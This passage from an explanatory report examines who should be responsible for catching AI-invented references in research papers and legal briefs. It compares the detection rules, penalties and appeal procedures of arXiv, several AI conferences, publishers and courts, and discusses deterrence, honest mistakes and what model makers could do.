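Every method of checking takes time, and people disagree about who should do it. The job could fall to the author who signs the work, the journal, conference or court that receives it, or the company whose model wrote the reference.

Many references go unchecked. *GhostCite* surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses, with 87.2% of respondents using AI tools in their work. Among authors, 41.5% admitted pasting ready-made bibliography entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Of all respondents, 74.5% thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors, and 70.2% strongly supported automated checks. The survey was small, and the real figures for authors and reviewers could be worse because people tend to understate their own carelessness.

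### The case for each

The best argument for making authors responsible is that they can check a reference with the least effort. Suppose a program finds no match for a chapter in a 1974 book. An editor might need an hour and a librarian's help to find out whether the chapter exists, but an author who has read it can send a scan in a minute. False alarms, which make screening laborious for everyone else, therefore take authors little time to resolve.

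Some authors think it is too much to expect them to check their references. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Grove (2026) quotes Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, who points out that errors get in as co-authors pass drafts back and forth, and that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. A more serious problem is that some authors won't check their references, regardless of the rules. Paper mills, for example, have little reason to care whether their references are real.

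A journal or conference can check everyone's references, including those of dishonest authors, before readers see them. Topaz and colleagues recommend automated checks before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found that review articles, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines, had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers.

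The main burden is the human review that follows. *GhostCite*'s team of 16 needed about a month to review 2,530 flagged references from 56,381 papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. At the same rate of flagging, arXiv would have about 1,900 references to review each month, enough work for about 12 people at the *GhostCite* team's pace. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), retelling a *Nature* story, reports that arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators, but they already handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day. Other subjects have poorer indexes than computer science, so checking their papers would probably produce more false alarms.

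The company behind a model could reduce the problem for all its users, including those who would never check their references. It can also use signals inside the model that authors and editors can't see. But it doesn't know which references a user will publish, and it can't stop people from using a less reliable model. Someone else still has to check references from other sources.

### Rules at arXiv and the conferences

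In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The examples 404 Media quotes include invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text. Tay notes that Dietterich posted the rule on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

The Next Web describes how arXiv reviews a case, and ICLR and ACL have published accounts of their own procedures:

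| | Trigger | Who confirms it | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | A moderator, then a section chair | One-year ban | Yes |
| ICLR 2026 | A nonexistent work or badly wrong details | Area chairs, then the programme chairs | Rejection | Yes |
| ACL 2026 | A nonexistent work | Programme chairs and senior area chairs | Rejection, even after acceptance | None mentioned |

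The consequences of an arXiv ban can last longer than a year. Dietterich announced that authors returning from a ban could post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted. Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically drops it after three such papers.

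Careful checking takes a lot of work, as ICLR's procedure shows. In November 2025 ICLR warned that invented references breached its Code of Ethics, and promised to act only when a senior reviewer had found concrete evidence. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero, a company working with the conference, then screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, and at least three people looked at each one. The organisers declined to say exactly how many papers they rejected for invented references. They rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for rule violations of all kinds, so at most 4% had confirmed invented references.

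ACL found its cases much later, in the final versions of papers it had accepted. It rejected more than 100 of these papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans, and its executive decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. EMNLP has a harsher rule for 2026. According to GPTZero, which supplies the screening software, a paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and all its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. Senior members of the programme committee examine the software's flags first.

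NeurIPS was slower to decide. After an outside analysis found invented references in papers from its 2025 conference, its board said it was "actively monitoring developments". The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) takes this as a sign that the leadership didn't know what to do. Its 2026 guidelines make NeurIPS authors fully responsible for verifying their citations. In its handbook, NeurIPS also reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication and inform other conferences when authors breach its Code of Ethics. Anyone can report a breach to a hotline, but the handbook's section on violations does not specify who judges the case or mention an appeal.

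### Publishers and courts

Publishers mostly leave the decision to editors. Frontiers screens manuscripts with its own AI tool, which flags possible reference problems in around 5% of them, and IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software across all the journals it owns. When Sage or Taylor & Francis finds an invented reference, it may reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the error neither affects the conclusions nor suggests wider misconduct. Springer Nature withdraws the submission. Alison Johnston's political economy journal also bars the authors from resubmitting the work.

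The British Educational Research Association uses software from Wiley that screens submissions and alerts its editors, who then decide whether to reject the article or ask the author for corrections. The association removed 19 published papers in May 2026, according to Grove. These publishers give some authors a chance to explain or revise, but none describes a formal appeal.

In court, the other side or the judge usually finds the invented case. The judge then asks the lawyer to explain and decides on a penalty, which the lawyer can appeal. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not stopped the problem elsewhere. Grove mentions two lawyers who repeatedly filed briefs with invented cases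 and were suspended for six months from practising in a major US appeals court. Courts can punish more severely than journals because they have legal authority over the people who appear before them.

### Do penalties reduce invention?

No published count appears to compare the rate of invented references before and after any of these rules. Sakai and colleagues counted affected papers at ACL's conferences, but only up to 2025, before the mass rejection. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, and they kept rising after the ban, but submission totals don't show how many papers contain invented references.

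The evidence from courts is equally unclear. Damien Charlotin's database has grown to more than 2,000 decisions since the fine in *Mata*, so fines have not ended the problem. But lawyers' use of AI has also grown, and nobody knows how many invented cases they would have cited without the threat of a fine.

ACL kept more than 100 papers with invented references out of its proceedings by screening for them. Asking authors to correct their references might have removed the invented ones too, so a penalty adds a benefit only if it makes other authors more careful.

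Whether a ban deters authors depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He argued that authors would have little reason to change if staff pursued only a few cases. If arXiv caught 2% of authors who submitted an invented reference and banned them for a year, the average penalty per offence would be a ban of about a week (0.02 × 365 days). Even that small risk might persuade an author to check the references, because a program can do it in minutes.

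A ban can also move the problem elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told *Nature* that banned researchers would post their work on other sites. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to accept the work, and that platforms needed to work together. The psychologist Brian Nosek told *Nature* he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, banning them could reduce that material considerably, but it would probably have less effect on invented references, because most affected papers contain only one or two.

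Researchers could test arXiv's rule by repeating Zhao and colleagues' audit and comparing arXiv with a similar site that has no such rule. Suppose 0.40% of references on each site are invented at the start, and a year later the rate is 0.45% on arXiv and 0.60% on the other site. The comparison would suggest that the rule had kept arXiv's rate a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, even though the rate rose. The researchers would also need to examine rejected manuscripts, because better screening could lower the rate on the site even if authors were no more careful.

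Other changes at arXiv make such a test harder. In January 2026 it began requiring authors to have an institutional email address and either earlier publications or an endorsement from an established user. In October it limited each author to two submissions a month. Either change could alter who submits papers, and therefore how many references are invented.

### Honest mistakes

Miller compares an invented reference to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He thinks citing a real work for something it doesn't say is much worse, because it is harder to recognise. The blog post *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague who regards invented references as "very much typos". If many citations are there only for show, as the post suggests, a false one may not affect a paper's conclusions.

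The biologist David Sanders disagrees. He told Grove that authors who don't check their references can't expect readers to trust their data, and that even unintentionally invented references can justify a retraction. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references also disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars, which could distort the citation counts that universities use to judge researchers.

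Both sides have a point, because the same error can come from very different conduct. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten sources and never opens them has not done the research that the references imply, but a false reference can also come from someone who read the paper and then let a program reformat the bibliography. Springer Nature corrects a published paper instead of retracting it if the authors can document what went wrong, such as an error by a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, propose treating invented references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a review of earlier studies.

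Existing rules protect honest authors to different degrees. Authors who copied the wrong AugMix title from OpenReview should have noticed the mistake, but a ban would be a harsh penalty for trusting an official record. arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, which should protect them if moderators look for the cause. EMNLP's rule is riskier because it covers any "unverifiable" reference, and an outsider may be unable to verify a real thesis or restricted report.

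Human review reduces this risk, and Badalova and Mayr advise against treating any tool's output as a final decision. Asking the author for a copy of the cited work before deciding would also help. It would quickly clear most real but obscure sources, and an author who had invented a reference could not easily comply. Some honest authors would be unable to provide a copy too, for example if they had read the only one in a distant archive, so authors would still need a way to appeal.

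### New authors and co-authors

Authors who cite apparently invented works tend to have fewer earlier publications, so penalties will fall disproportionately on newcomers. That isn't unfair in itself if newcomers commit more of the offences, but the same ban probably does more damage to someone starting a career. An established professor can often meet arXiv's condition for returning by posting papers that journals have already accepted, while a doctoral student may have no accepted papers to post.

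Selective enforcement could make this worse. One critic on X predicted that arXiv would apply the policy according to people's institutions and fame. Dietterich conceded that both the software that screens for AI-written text and the moderators could be biased. Because that software checks the prose rather than the references, it might miss a researcher who writes every sentence by hand but gets references from a chatbot, and it could flag someone who uses AI to polish their English but checks every reference.

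arXiv typically holds everyone who agreed to be listed on a paper responsible for it, so a junior author could be banned for a reference that a senior colleague added. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would ask a collaboration with thousands of authors to identify and discipline the person responsible, rather than suspend every member. Smaller teams could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

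### What model makers do

None of these rules penalises the company whose model invented the reference. Companies still have some reason to fix the problem, since customers want reliable answers. The most direct remedy is to train a model to decline when it is unsure, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in the biomedical test. But some users will then go without a reference that the model could have given correctly, and others may switch to a chatbot that always answers.

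Linking citations to fetched records has a smaller drawback. Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to work this way. A checking service matched 93 of them, and the other seven were also real. The sample is small, but the result is far better than those for chatbots citing from memory.

Makers also warn users that chatbots can make mistakes. A general warning appears beside both true and false references, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to look up. Makers could help more by marking each reference that the model wrote without fetching a record, because users would know which to check first.

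Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published how often their late-2026 models invent references. A useful figure would have to cover obscure works as well as famous ones, include results with and without web search, and show how often the model declined to answer. Editors could then judge how much screening they still needed, and users could choose between models.

Miller expects invented references to disappear within a few years, or even months. The best models' near-perfect record on Thai statutes gives his prediction some support, though there is no comparable result for scholarly papers. Even if he is right, publishers will still have to deal with the invented references already in print. Topaz and colleagues therefore recommend screening published papers as well as new submissions, and giving fabricated references their own category in research-integrity databases.
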